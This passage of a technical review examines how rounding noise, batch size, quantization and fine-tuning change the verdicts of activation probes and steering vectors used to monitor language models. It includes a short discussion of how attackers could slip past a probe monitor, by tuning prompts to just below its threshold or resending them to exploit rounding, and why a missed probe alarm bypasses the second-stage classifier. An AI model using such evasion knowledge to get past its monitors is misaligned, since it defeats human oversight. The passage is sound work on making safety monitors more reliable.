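Khatri found that real noise tends to be larger along the directions in which the data vary most. Suppose half of δ's squared length lies in 50 such directions, and w lies among them. The standard deviation of w · δ is then √(0.5/50) = 0.1, more than six times what it would be if the noise were spread evenly. Margins are usually larger along these directions too. If the noise were 1% of the data's spread in every direction, the noise and the margins would grow by the same factor and the flip rate would stay the same. Flips become more likely when w · δ is large compared with the distance between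 the two classes, for example when w puts weight on an outlier channel that has little to do with the label.

A formula can turn a margin into a flip probability if the noise follows a bell curve. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, tested one for the largest output of a matrix multiplication:

P(flip) = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

Δ is the gap between the top two outputs, σ is the noise in each, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By the same reasoning, the probability that rounding changes a linear probe's verdict is Φ(−|w · x + b| / s), where s is the standard deviation of w · δ.

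Yashwanth multiplied random matrices 10,000 times, both alone and in a batch of 16. The formula predicted flips in 1.36% of bf16 trials and 0.17% of fp16 trials, but none occurred. Yashwanth attributes this to correlation between the errors, but exact ties are a more likely explanation. The two predictions differ by a factor of 8, which is how much the frequency of exact ties should differ between the formats, while the measured noise differed by a factor of only 2.2. For an exact tie, the formula predicts a 50% chance of a flip however small the noise is. In practice, rounding leaves many outputs unchanged, so the tie remains and the software breaks it the same way. A probe's score sums thousands of small errors, so a bell curve should fit its error better.

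### Verdicts at the prompt

Khatri trained 768 probes on the activations described earlier. Each was either a linear probe (logistic regression) or a small neural network with one or three hidden layers. Each learned either to spot spam among text messages or to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Khatri trained every probe at batch size 4 in one number format, then tested it in the other formats and at batch sizes 8 and 16.

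At the last prompt token, 74% of these changes left accuracy unchanged. The largest difference in accuracy in 1,392 comparisons was 0.47 percentage points, or five of the 1,066 film reviews in the test set.

Khatri then gave the same probe the activations from two runs and compared its verdicts text by text. This part used only probes trained in fp32 on the last block. At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts flipped, about one in 1,300. That average pools very different configurations:

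| What changed | Flips at the prompt | Flips at generated token 20 | Same tokens | Diverged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no cases |
| Batch size, fp16 | 0.018% | 0.63% | 0.04% | 15.8% |
| Batch size, bf16 | 0.14% | 3.6% | 0.28% | 13.2% |
| fp32 to bf16 | 0.12% | 4.4% | 0.24% | 12.9% |
| All comparisons | 0.076% | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.9% |

The last two columns split the results at token 20 by whether the two runs had produced the same tokens. The third row is more relevant than the pooled figures to an operator who serves a model in bf16, and its prompt flip rate is nearly twice the average.

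Changing the batch size flipped the probe's verdict on eight times as many prompts in bf16 as in fp16. The noise was also about eight times larger in bf16, so the flip rate was proportional to the noise, as expected from the density argument.

In fp32, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts across the four token positions. Nearly all of Llama's and Qwen's prompt activations were identical to the last bit, so no probe could have given a different verdict on them. Gemma's errors were about ten thousand times smaller than in bf16, and if its flip rate shrank in proportion, flips would be far too rare to show up in a test of this size. The result makes fp32 attractive for audits on similar hardware, but it provides little information about the probes.

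The last block's activation at the end of the prompt also determines the first generated token. Changing the batch size in bf16 changed that token in 2.1% of cases, 15 times as often as it changed the probe's verdict.

### Verdicts on generated tokens

By the 20th generated token, 25% of the bf16 runs had diverged from their counterparts at another batch size, compared with 3.6% of the fp16 runs. No fp32 text diverged.

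Rounding flipped a probe's verdict mostly when it also changed the text. Across all comparisons, the share of verdicts that flipped rose from 0.87% at token 5 to 1.64% at token 10 and 2.76% at token 20. When the tokens matched, the rate stayed between 0.12% and 0.15%. At token 20, diverged texts made up about a fifth of the evaluations but 96% of the flips.

The flip rate among diverged texts was similar for every change of batch size or format, at 12.5% to 15.8%. The number format therefore affects these verdicts mainly by determining how often the text diverges. In bf16, 26% of texts diverged at some recorded position, and multiplying this by a flip rate of 13% gives 3.4%. Adding 0.2% for texts that stayed the same gives 3.6%, which matches the measured flip rate.

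The flip rate in this group rose from 3.75% at token 5 to 12.9% at token 20, mostly because more of the texts had diverged by then. Khatri put a text in the group if it diverged at any recorded position, and only a third of the group had diverged by token 5. The flip rate among that third was therefore about 11%, not far below the rate at token 20. If the rate for diverged texts stays near 13% in longer answers, a probe that uses a single late token could flip on roughly one text in eight once nearly all answers diverge. Khatri's experiment stops at token 20, so this is an extrapolation.

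Whether a message is spam doesn't depend on how the model continues it, so when two verdicts differ in these tasks, one must be wrong. Diverged texts were no harder to classify than matching ones, since average accuracy differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Instead, the probes were less reliable at later tokens, with accuracy on matching texts falling from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at token 20. If a probe with 88% accuracy made unrelated errors on two versions of a text, its verdicts would differ 21% of the time. They differed only 13% of the time, so the probe often made the same error on both.

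Flips on matching text were about twice as common during generation as at the prompt. Lower accuracy also helps explain this difference, because it means more texts lie near the boundary. Another likely cause is that some texts counted as matching were actually different. Khatri recorded only the first token and tokens 5, 10 and 20, so two runs could differ at token 12, agree again at token 20 and still count as matching.

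### Why accuracy hides most flips

Accuracy measures how many verdicts are right but not which ones. If 14 verdicts change from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, 26 have changed, but the number of correct verdicts has fallen by only two. Machine-learning researchers call the share of changed verdicts churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases. The upper figure is the sum of their error rates, and *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that no two classifiers can disagree more often than that sum.

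In Khatri's data, the flip rate was twice the average accuracy change at the prompt and nine times as large at token 20. These ratios depend on the size of the test set. If n verdicts flip and each is equally likely to become right or wrong, the number of correct verdicts changes by about 0.8√n. At the prompt, less than one verdict flipped in a typical comparison, so there were rarely opposite flips to cancel. At token 20, about 26 flipped, and most of their effects on accuracy cancelled. A larger test set makes accuracy an even worse guide to stability, although it measures accuracy more precisely. With 100,000 test texts and the flip rate seen at token 20, accuracy would change by only about 0.04 points while 2.76% of verdicts flipped.

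Compression is an extreme case of rounding. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) compares a small reward model, which picks the better of two answers, before and after 4-bit quantization. Of its 2,985 decisions, 60 changed from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.03 percentage points, although 4% of the decisions had changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already found many such flips in compressed language models whose accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

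Flips in Khatri's test were nearly symmetric. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts changed from the first class to the second, and 6,813 changed from the second to the first. An operator would therefore lose about as many alarms as they gained. The probes' ranking of texts also barely changed. AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, moved by at most 0.05 points.

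These averages may be enough for an operator who only wants to know how many attacks a monitor catches. But someone who appeals a blocked request, or an auditor who tries to reproduce an alarm, depends on a single verdict, so Khatri recommends reporting agreement for each text.

### Limits and independent checks

Each position in Khatri's comparison has 488,070 evaluations, but they reuse the same 1,870 test texts across models, probes and pairs of runs, so the few hundred flips at the prompt could come from far fewer borderline texts. Classifying spam and film sentiment is also easy. Requests for help with cyberattacks often resemble ordinary security work, as Kramár and colleagues point out, so more of them probably lie near a probe's boundary.

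The models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the batches contain at most 16 short texts. Busy servers process larger batches of uneven lengths and often split a model across GPUs. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that runs probes inside vLLM under these conditions, but its accuracy check used tiny random models in fp32 and didn't measure flips. The check does guard against a much larger error than rounding. In Llama-type models, vLLM returns the MLP output separately from the rest of the residual stream, and a monitor that reads only the MLP output gets a vector with a relative error of about 100%.

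Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) provide an independent check on the token results in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B one at a time and in batches of 32, then compared 32,640 next-token choices. Batching changed 320 choices in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32. In a separate fp16 run, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart for all 62 changed choices.

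They also found that batch size happens to have no effect at some text lengths. With texts of 384 tokens in bf16, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top scores in about 54% of cases, while a batch of 32 never changed it. With 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes had any effect. Khatri padded every text to 128 tokens, so the measured flip rates are specific to that length as well as to the hardware. A developer who happens to test at a length where batch size has no effect could wrongly conclude that a monitor is perfectly stable.

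*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports similar changes in answers to 225 multiple-choice questions. Running requests in batches of eight instead of one at a time changed six of Qwen3-4B's answers with one method and five with another. The number of correct answers never changed by more than three.

There is less evidence on probes themselves. Khatri cites an August 2026 paper, written with Dun Li Chan, that re-tested safety probes across model families and found that batch size left prompt activations largely unaffected. This agrees with the later results, but the two papers share an author. No independent group seems to have repeated the count of verdict flips.

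Whether flips are equally likely in both directions also needs testing on safety tasks. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examines whether a model's refusals depend on the other requests in its batch. It finds no overall effect, but the rare changes were more often toward unsafe answers. The test could detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, far larger than any change in probe accuracy that Khatri saw.

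Khatri trained each probe with one random seed, so there is no direct comparison between rounding and retraining. Other work suggests that retraining matters more. Kramár and colleagues found that probes, especially nonlinear ones, varied widely with their random starting weights. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) trained linear probes on GPT-2 to classify film sentiment and news topics. Changing the sample of training texts gave probe directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Storing the activations in an 8-bit format with a relative error of 0.55%, about the size of Gemma's bf16 noise, gave a cosine similarity of 1.000. Retraining a probe is therefore likely to change more verdicts than changing the batch size.

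### Monitors with very few false alarms

A production monitor has to keep false alarms extremely rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Khatri's bf16 flip rate at the prompt is 0.14%, so verdict changes from rounding might seem to outnumber the monitor's alarms.

It wouldn't, because the flip rate depends on the density of texts at the threshold. Khatri's probes put theirs between two classes of similar importance, while a misuse monitor puts it far out in the tail of harmless traffic. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and rounding moves each score by about 1% of the curve's standard deviation. Changing the configuration then has this effect on a million harmless prompts:

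| False-alarm rate | Alarms | Alarms that disappear | Share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 1,590 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 106 | 1.1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 7 | 1.4% |

Rounding adds about as many alarms as it removes. Moving the threshold into the tail reduces the total number of flips more than a hundredfold, but each alarm becomes somewhat less likely to recur. Real scores may have a thicker tail than a bell curve, and unusual prompts may have more noise than average, so the table gives only rough magnitudes.

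Attackers revise their prompts until they get past a monitor, which can leave many attacks scoring just below its threshold, where a small rounding error can change the verdict. An attacker could also resend an identical prompt at a busier time, hoping that different rounding will bring its score below the threshold, although rewording the prompt would change the score much more.

Khatri tested one stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that threshold, the share of positive examples caught changed by at most 0.34 percentage points. But for film reviews, the threshold depends on about five of the roughly 530 negative examples, and a 1% false-alarm rate is still 20 times Anthropic's flag rate.

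Even setting such a threshold takes a lot of data. If an operator puts it just above the highest score among m harmless examples, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is (1 − α)^m. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates that 59 independent examples are needed to be 95% confident of a rate below 5%. By the same formula, a rate below 0.05% requires about 6,000 examples, several times the size of Khatri's test sets.

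Counting flips directly at that threshold would take even more prompts, since the table implies that only about one in 70,000 flips. A method that takes less computation is to measure w · δ on a few hundred texts under two configurations, find the density of scores near the threshold in ordinary traffic, and multiply the average size of w · δ by that density to estimate the flip rate.

The design of the monitor can reduce the effect of a flip. In the Anthropic system, a linear probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, so flipping the probe's verdict on a harmless exchange usually only adds some computation. A flip that lets an attack through is more serious, because the attack never reaches the second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also average the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens, which reduces rounding noise that the tokens don't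 share.

### Nearest-neighbor and sparse-autoencoder readouts

Some monitors classify a new activation by its closest stored examples, and rounding can reorder those examples. Khatri found an average overlap of 95% between two runs' lists of ten neighbors at the prompt in bf16. Overlap here means the number of neighbors in both lists divided by the number in either. Replacing one neighbor in a list of ten lowers the overlap to 9/11, or 82%, so the overlap would average 95% if a little over a quarter of texts had one neighbor replaced and the rest had none.

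Shorter lists of neighbors were less stable. When the batch size changed in bf16, the overlap was 94.2% for lists of 5 and 95.9% for lists of 50. At generated token 20, by which point some of the texts had diverged, the overlap fell to 43.5% and 50.6%.

These figures overstate the risk to a monitor in two ways. Khatri recomputed every activation in both runs, while a deployed monitor would compare one new activation with a fixed set of stored ones. And replacing one neighbor among ten changes the verdict only if the new neighbor has a different label and the vote was already close. Khatri didn't train a nearest-neighbor monitor, so the flip rate for one is unknown. A developer can make such a monitor steadier by taking more neighbors or by using average distances instead of votes.

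Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few active features, also tolerate rounding well as long as nobody retrains them. Yeung trained one on GPT-2's fp32 activations and then gave it activations from a bf16 run, which differed by about 1%. The features' values in the two runs had an average correlation of 0.998. Rounding could still flip some features, because the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest for each token, and a near-tie between the 32nd and 33rd could switch one off and the other on.

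Retraining on the bf16 activations changed far more. Only about half of the original features reappeared, counting a feature as the same if its values correlated above 0.9 with the original's. For tiny changes, the size of the change barely affected the result. When Yeung altered one in a million stored numbers by the smallest step fp32 allows, retraining recovered 70.5% of the features. Retraining with a different random seed recovered 23%.

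Features that had also appeared under two other random seeds were much more dependable than the rest, and 94% of them survived retraining on the bf16 activations. A developer who builds a monitor on one feature should therefore choose it from this group and keep the autoencoder fixed when the serving configuration changes.

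## Probes and steering vectors on quantized models

Quantization changes the model's weights, whereas so far only the arithmetic has varied. It usually stores the weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Operators often quantize a model after someone has trained a probe or computed a steering vector on the original, then keep using that probe or vector on the quantized model.

### A fixed error instead of a varying one

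Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Quantization replaces W with W + E, where E holds the rounding error of each weight, so the output becomes

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

E stays the same while the operator serves that quantized model, so the same text produces the same error Ex on every run, plus ordinary bf16 noise. Khatri found that batch-size noise, by contrast, changes when the batch size changes.

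A fixed E can also push every text the same way. If μ is the layer's average input, then

Ex = Eμ + E(x − μ)

Eμ is the same for every text, and only E(x − μ) varies. For a linear probe that reads this output, the error Eμ adds the constant w · Eμ to every score, which is equivalent to moving the probe's threshold. Outlier channels increase the length of μ, which makes a large shift more likely.

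### How large the error is

*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) measured the change in two models with about 2 billion parameters each, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, using two quantization methods from the bitsandbytes library. The INT8 method rounds the weights to 8 bits and does most of the multiplication with 8-bit activations. NF4 rounds the weights to 4 bits, using levels suited to normally distributed numbers, and computes in bf16.

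In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) tracked quantization error through the 64 blocks of Qwen3-32B. They quantized only the weights, using NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which every 16 values share a scale.

| Change | Relative change in activations | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size in bf16 (Khatri) | 0.5–1.3% | last prompt token |
| INT8 (Makarov) | 2–3% | average over a text's tokens |
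| NF4 (Makarov) | 7–11% | average over a text's tokens |
| NVFP4 weights (Chen and colleagues) | about 15–25% | single tokens, after the last block |

These rows measure slightly different things, and the models and depths differ as well. Makarov's figures average over a text's tokens, which cancels some of the error that varies from token to token, so the change is probably larger for a monitor that reads a single token. Still, 4-bit weights clearly disturb the activations several times as much as a change of batch size does, and perhaps more than ten times as much.

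### Why the error grows slowly

An error of 15% to 25% is surprisingly small after 64 blocks. The quantized weight matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.996 with the originals, which corresponds to an error of roughly 9% in each matrix. When Chen and colleagues quantized a version of Qwen3-32B with random weights, each matrix had nearly the same error, but the final relative error in the activations was 6.7 times as large as in the trained model. Training must therefore have made the model better at limiting the error.

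To find out how, they compared the error e that enters a block with the error g in the block's own update. The error that leaves the block is e + g, so

‖e + g‖² − ‖e‖² = ‖g‖² + 2 e · g

If e and g are unrelated, e · g is close to zero and the squared error grows by ‖g‖². If g points partly against e, the last term is negative and the error grows more slowly. This term cancelled half of the growth over the first 48 blocks in the trained model but was negligible in the random model.

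Chen and colleagues then removed the part of g that opposed e in blocks 17 to 48, keeping the length of g the same, and the final relative error nearly tripled. When they reversed g wherever it opposed e, the error rose by a factor of 8.4.

This need not conflict with Tarawneh's finding that fresh and inherited errors in small networks are nearly independent, because g is the sum of the fresh error from the block's quantized weights and the block's response to inherited error (J_l e_l in the error recursion). The opposition could come entirely from that response, much as Patrawala and colleagues found that layers partly reverse their neighbors' updates. If so, the same mechanism should also damp bf16 noise, though Chen and colleagues tested only quantization.

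The remaining error still affects the output. NVFP4 changed the most likely next token at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text, while average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

### When quantization deletes small values

The length of an error doesn't fully determine how much harm it does. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the residual stream to 4 bits at one block. For comparison, they replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same size in each coordinate, or kept the error but flipped its signs at random. The models were much better at copying and retrieving information from the prompt with either substitute than with the real rounding error.

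The real error did more harm because a shared scale rounds small values to zero, as described earlier for INT8. When a coordinate h_j becomes zero, its error is −h_j, and a linear probe loses w_j h_j from its score. A probe that relies on many small coordinates therefore loses much of its signal. Random noise of the same size would mostly average out.

Deployed systems usually quantize the inputs to the weight matrices and leave the residual stream in 16 bits, so a probe on the stream wouldn't lose coordinates this directly. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that the error behaved much more like random noise when they rotated the activations before quantizing them, a remedy for large channels mentioned earlier.

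Even then, the models lost knowledge. At the best settings for each model, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 6% to 16%, and accuracy on trivia questions fell by 10% to 23%. Each model lost 3 to 17 times as many correct answers as it gained. The verdict flips from bf16 noise were split almost evenly between the two directions, so 4-bit activations can cause a one-sided loss that ordinary rounding doesn't. The paper measured these changes in the models' outputs and didn't test probes.

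### Frozen probes after a model update

The most extensive test of probes on changed models is Duan (2026), *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts the model should refuse. Each probe used the last prompt token at one of six layers. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to versions of the same models that someone might plausibly deploy.

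Some of these versions were only quantized, and others were also fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. QLoRA trains this correction on a model already quantized to NF4. Duan completed 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

The main measure was AUC, the same quantity as AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing:

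| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ (weights only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

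Quantization caused a drop of 0.05 or more in only 16 of 840 cells, and it never pushed a probe below 0.70. The cells aren't independent. Each group of five shares the same model, update, monitor and layer, and has overlapping training samples, so the 840 cells cover only 168 different cases. The methods in the second and third rows also ran only on Qwen. But the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is so wide that these limitations barely affect the comparison.

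The merged LoRA row also serves as a check on rounding. An operator can compute the original layer and the LoRA correction separately and add the results, or add the correction to the weights beforehand. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but round differently. The median difference in AUC between matching cells was zero, and almost exactly the same probes failed in both cases, so the damage came from the training rather than the rounding.

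Updates harmed some monitors much more often than others. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for the monitor that detects personal information, but in only 8% for the one that detects prompts the model should refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions had learned to rewrite text containing personal information, which may explain part of the difference. But changing a behavior doesn't necessarily ruin the monitor for it, since fine-tuning for refusals did little harm to the refusal probe.

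Duan's explanation for the gap is that quantization methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs, while fine-tuning deliberately changes them and can move the internal directions that a probe relies on. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't track those directions.

### Verdict flips that AUC doesn't count

A fixed quantization error can add the same constant to every score. This doesn't change AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

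Shifting every score by the same amount changes how many prompts a monitor flags but leaves its AUC the same. The monitor in the earlier example flags 500 harmless prompts in a million, with scores that follow a bell curve. If quantization raises every score by a tenth of the curve's standard deviation, the monitor flags about 710. If quantization lowers every score by that amount, the monitor flags about 350 and misses more attacks.

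An operator can correct a shift like this by resetting the threshold using scores from the quantized model. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the operator can restore the old false-alarm rate using ordinary, unlabeled traffic.

Duan also measured recall, the share of positive examples caught, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Depending on the monitor, the median fell by 3 to 12 percentage points, but these figures combine all updates, and two-thirds of the cells involve fine-tuning. The test sets contain at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-alarm rate depends on one or two of them.

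Khatri's results allow a rough estimate of how many verdicts would flip on a quantized model, which neither Khatri nor Duan counted. Changing the batch size in bf16 moved activations by about 1% and flipped 0.14% of verdicts at the prompt. If quantization error acts like the same kind of random noise, only larger, flips would increase in proportion to it, to about 0.3–0.4% for INT8 and 1–1.5% for NF4. The rates could be higher if quantization shifts the scores in the same direction, or if many cases fall near the monitor's threshold.

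Accuracy can also stay the same while a model's own answers change, as with the 4-bit reward model described earlier. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports a similar effect from quantizing only the stored keys and values. In tests of Qwen3-4B on 3,380 questions, graded answers flipped twice as often with an 8-bit cache as they did when the requests were merely reordered, but accuracy held steady.

### Realigning a stale probe

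A probe can fail because the model no longer represents the information the probe was trained to detect, or because the representation has moved. Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so in most cases a linear probe could still detect the information.

Retraining requires labelled examples, but realignment doesn't. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and saves both activations for each prompt. Call them x for the old model and x′ for the new one. The developer then looks for a matrix A that turns new activations into old ones, for example by minimizing

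Σ ‖A x′ − x‖²

over all the prompts. The frozen probe reads A x′ instead of x′. For a linear probe, this adds no work when the model is running, because

w · (A x′) + b = (Aᵀw) · x′ + b

The developer can compute the new weights Aᵀw once and store them. The same matrix A works for every probe at a given layer, since A doesn't depend on what a probe detects.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from three fine-tuned updates. In 105 of them, the probe hadn't deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111 by a lenient standard, which counted a repair if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. The results were much better than this standard required. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model.

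Pairing each activation with one from the wrong prompt made the probes much worse, as did using a random rotation for A. The repair therefore depends on a real correspondence between the two models. It also requires access to the old model, and the prompts used to fit A should resemble the traffic the monitor will run on.

Few probes needed repair on models that had only been quantized, and the repair tests didn't include these models. Realignment could help on them by removing a shared shift, provided the fit includes a constant term as well as A. It can't help with batch-size noise, because a map that fits one draw of random noise won't fit the next.

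Checking every probe after every update takes time, so Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. For types of update not in its training data, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. The ranking is accurate enough to decide which probes to check first, but not to replace the checks.

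### Probes on relative representations

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to make the probe less dependent on exact coordinates. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each activation by its angle to every anchor's activation:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), ..., angle(x, a_k)]

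The probe learns from these k angles. If a change to the model alters an activation's length but not its direction, the angles stay the same. The "global" version joins the activations of several layers into one vector before computing the angles.

Following Duan's approach, Bakker and Louizos trained probes to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that merely look unsafe, then quantized the models. AUC changed by this many points out of 100:

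| Model and format | Standard probe | Angles at one layer | Angles over six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, INT8 | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NF4 | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, INT8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NF4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

Quantization barely affected AUC in the 7-billion-parameter model, as Duan found. In the smaller model, standard probes lost several times as much AUC as Duan's typical probe, though most of the loss occurred at one of the six layers. An operator who quantizes a small model therefore has more reason to test the probe.

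Joining six layers seems to help more than using angles. On the smaller model, probes using angles at one layer lost about as much AUC as standard probes under INT8 and only slightly less under NF4. Perhaps one badly affected layer matters less when the vector also contains five others. A standard probe trained on all six layers would test this, but Bakker and Louizos don't report one for this experiment.

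Fine-tuning again did more harm. Standard probes lost 5 to 10 points after LoRA or QLoRA training on refusals, while the six-layer version lost at most about 4. Recomputing the anchors' activations on the updated model gave no consistent improvement, so the developer can keep the old ones.

These results also cast doubt on Duan's conclusion that QLoRA is especially damaging. Duan's LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training, while the QLoRA figure covers only safety training. Bakker and Louizos used the same refusal data for both methods and found QLoRA slightly worse in two of four comparisons, slightly better in one, and clearly better in the fourth. The difference in Duan's table may therefore come from the training data rather than the quantized base.

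### Extracting a steering vector at each precision

A developer who wants to steer a quantized model can compute a new vector on it or reuse the original model's vector. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) tested new vectors on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran the same contrasting pairs of texts through fp16, INT8 and NF4 versions of each model, then computed a separate vector for each version from the difference in average activations.

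The resulting vectors were similar to the fp16 vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4. The lowest values came from Llama-3.1-8B and the highest NF4 values from Gemma-2-9B. A cosine of 0.945 still means an angle of 19 degrees, which gives the NF4 vector a component perpendicular to the fp16 vector that is about a third of its own length.

Makarov found that NF4 moved the difference between average toxic and non-toxic activations by 11% to 13% of its length. This corresponds to a cosine of about 0.99, similar to the result for Gemma-2-9B. Such a difference is usually much shorter than the averages themselves, so small errors in the averages could change it a lot. If the averages have length 100 and differ by a vector of length 10, unrelated shifts of 9% in each would move the difference by about 13, more than its length. Makarov measured a much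 smaller change, so subtraction must remove most of the error. A shift that affects both kinds of text equally cancels out, and averaging over thousands of texts reduces errors specific to one text.

The choice of texts affects the vector nearly as much as the number format does. Makarov estimates that quantizing to NF4 moved the vector at most about 1.5 times as far as recomputing it from an entirely new set of texts would.

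### Costs at equal effect

Steering usually makes a model somewhat worse at other tasks. Comparing this cost at the same strength α would be unfair if one version of the model simply responded more strongly. Bhandari and Wade therefore compared versions at the same behavioral effect. In their sentiment test, they set a target effect from the fp16 model, usually half of the strongest change they could produce. For each version, they then found the strength α* that reached the target and calculated

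cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at α*

with accuracy measured on 200 school math problems. Subtracting the fp16 cost from the quantized model's cost gives the extra cost due to quantization. The table gives both this extra cost and the accuracy without any steering. Bhandari and Wade didn't run the sentiment test on Gemma.

| Model | Unsteered accuracy: fp16 | INT8 | NF4 | Extra steering cost: INT8 | NF4 |
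|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 90.6% | 87.7% | −1.1 points | +1.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 87.4% | 84.2% | +1.2 points | +1.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5% | 48.0% | 36.5% | −2.4 points | −8.0 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.7% | 82.4% | 76.7% | – | – |

Pooled over the three models, the extra drop from steering was −1.0 points for INT8, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to +0.7. Bhandari and Wade had decided in advance to call two drops equivalent if the interval for their difference stayed within 3 points of zero, and this one did. The NF4 result is inconclusive. The estimate was −1.7 points with an interval from −6.7 to +3.3, so the drop could be about the same as before quantization, or several points larger or smaller.

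Most of this uncertainty comes from Mistral. Steering seems to reduce its math accuracy by 8 points less in NF4 than in fp16, but NF4 had lowered that accuracy by 18 points before any steering. The quantized model solved only a third of the problems, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Quantization harmed Mistral far more than steering did, and comparing only the drops from steering would have hidden this.

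The choice of accuracy test also mattered. Bhandari and Wade added the vector only at the last token of each generation step. They first tried a multiple-choice benchmark that the model answers in a single step, and accuracy stayed flat however strongly they steered. When they added the vector at every token instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. A developer who used the single-step test with last-token steering would wrongly conclude that steering does not reduce accuracy.

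Bhandari and Wade also steered the length of the model's reasoning, which behaved less smoothly. Steering could make answers gradually longer until they ran on without ending, but it could shorten them by at most 12% to 30% before the model abruptly produced nothing. Neither INT8 nor NF4 changed this pattern much. The equal-effect method failed here because the empty answers often counted as the strongest effect, which put the method's target at the edge of the collapse. Bhandari and Wade fixed this by excluding steering strengths at which more than 10% of answers failed, but they don't claim a firm result for length.

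### Reusing a full-precision vector

Bhandari and Wade left open whether an operator can reuse the original vector on a quantized model. Makarov tested this on the task of reducing toxic language, comparing the plain difference of averages with a more elaborate method based on optimal transport, which matches two distributions with the smallest total distance. The transport method groups toxic and non-toxic activations into clusters, matches the clusters, and moves each token mainly along the paths of the clusters nearest to it.

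Makarov applied each map to the NF4 model in two versions, one computed on the original model and one recomputed on the NF4 model. For the plain vector and two of the clustered maps, none of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference in toxicity. This doesn't rule out a difference, but the 95% intervals limit any extra toxicity from reusing the version from the original model to 14% of the toxicity that remains with the plain vector.

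In four of six comparisons, a fourth map did better when Makarov reused it than when it was recomputed. Even at full precision, changing the random seed for the clustering moved this map by 12% to 29%. Recomputing a vector on the quantized model isn't automatically safer, because it replaces a small mismatch with new sampling error.

The most selective clustered map also kept its advantage. At the highest strength, it left 29% to 60% less toxicity than the plain vector on the quantized models, compared with 39% and 61% less at full precision.

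As with Mistral, quantization changed the models' behavior even without steering. NF4 alone raised average toxicity by 12% in Granite and 8% in Gemma, though the evidence for Gemma is weaker. An operator should therefore measure the quantized model's behavior without steering first. Otherwise, they may mistake an increase in the model's toxicity for a decrease in the vector's effectiveness.

### Scaling the steering strength

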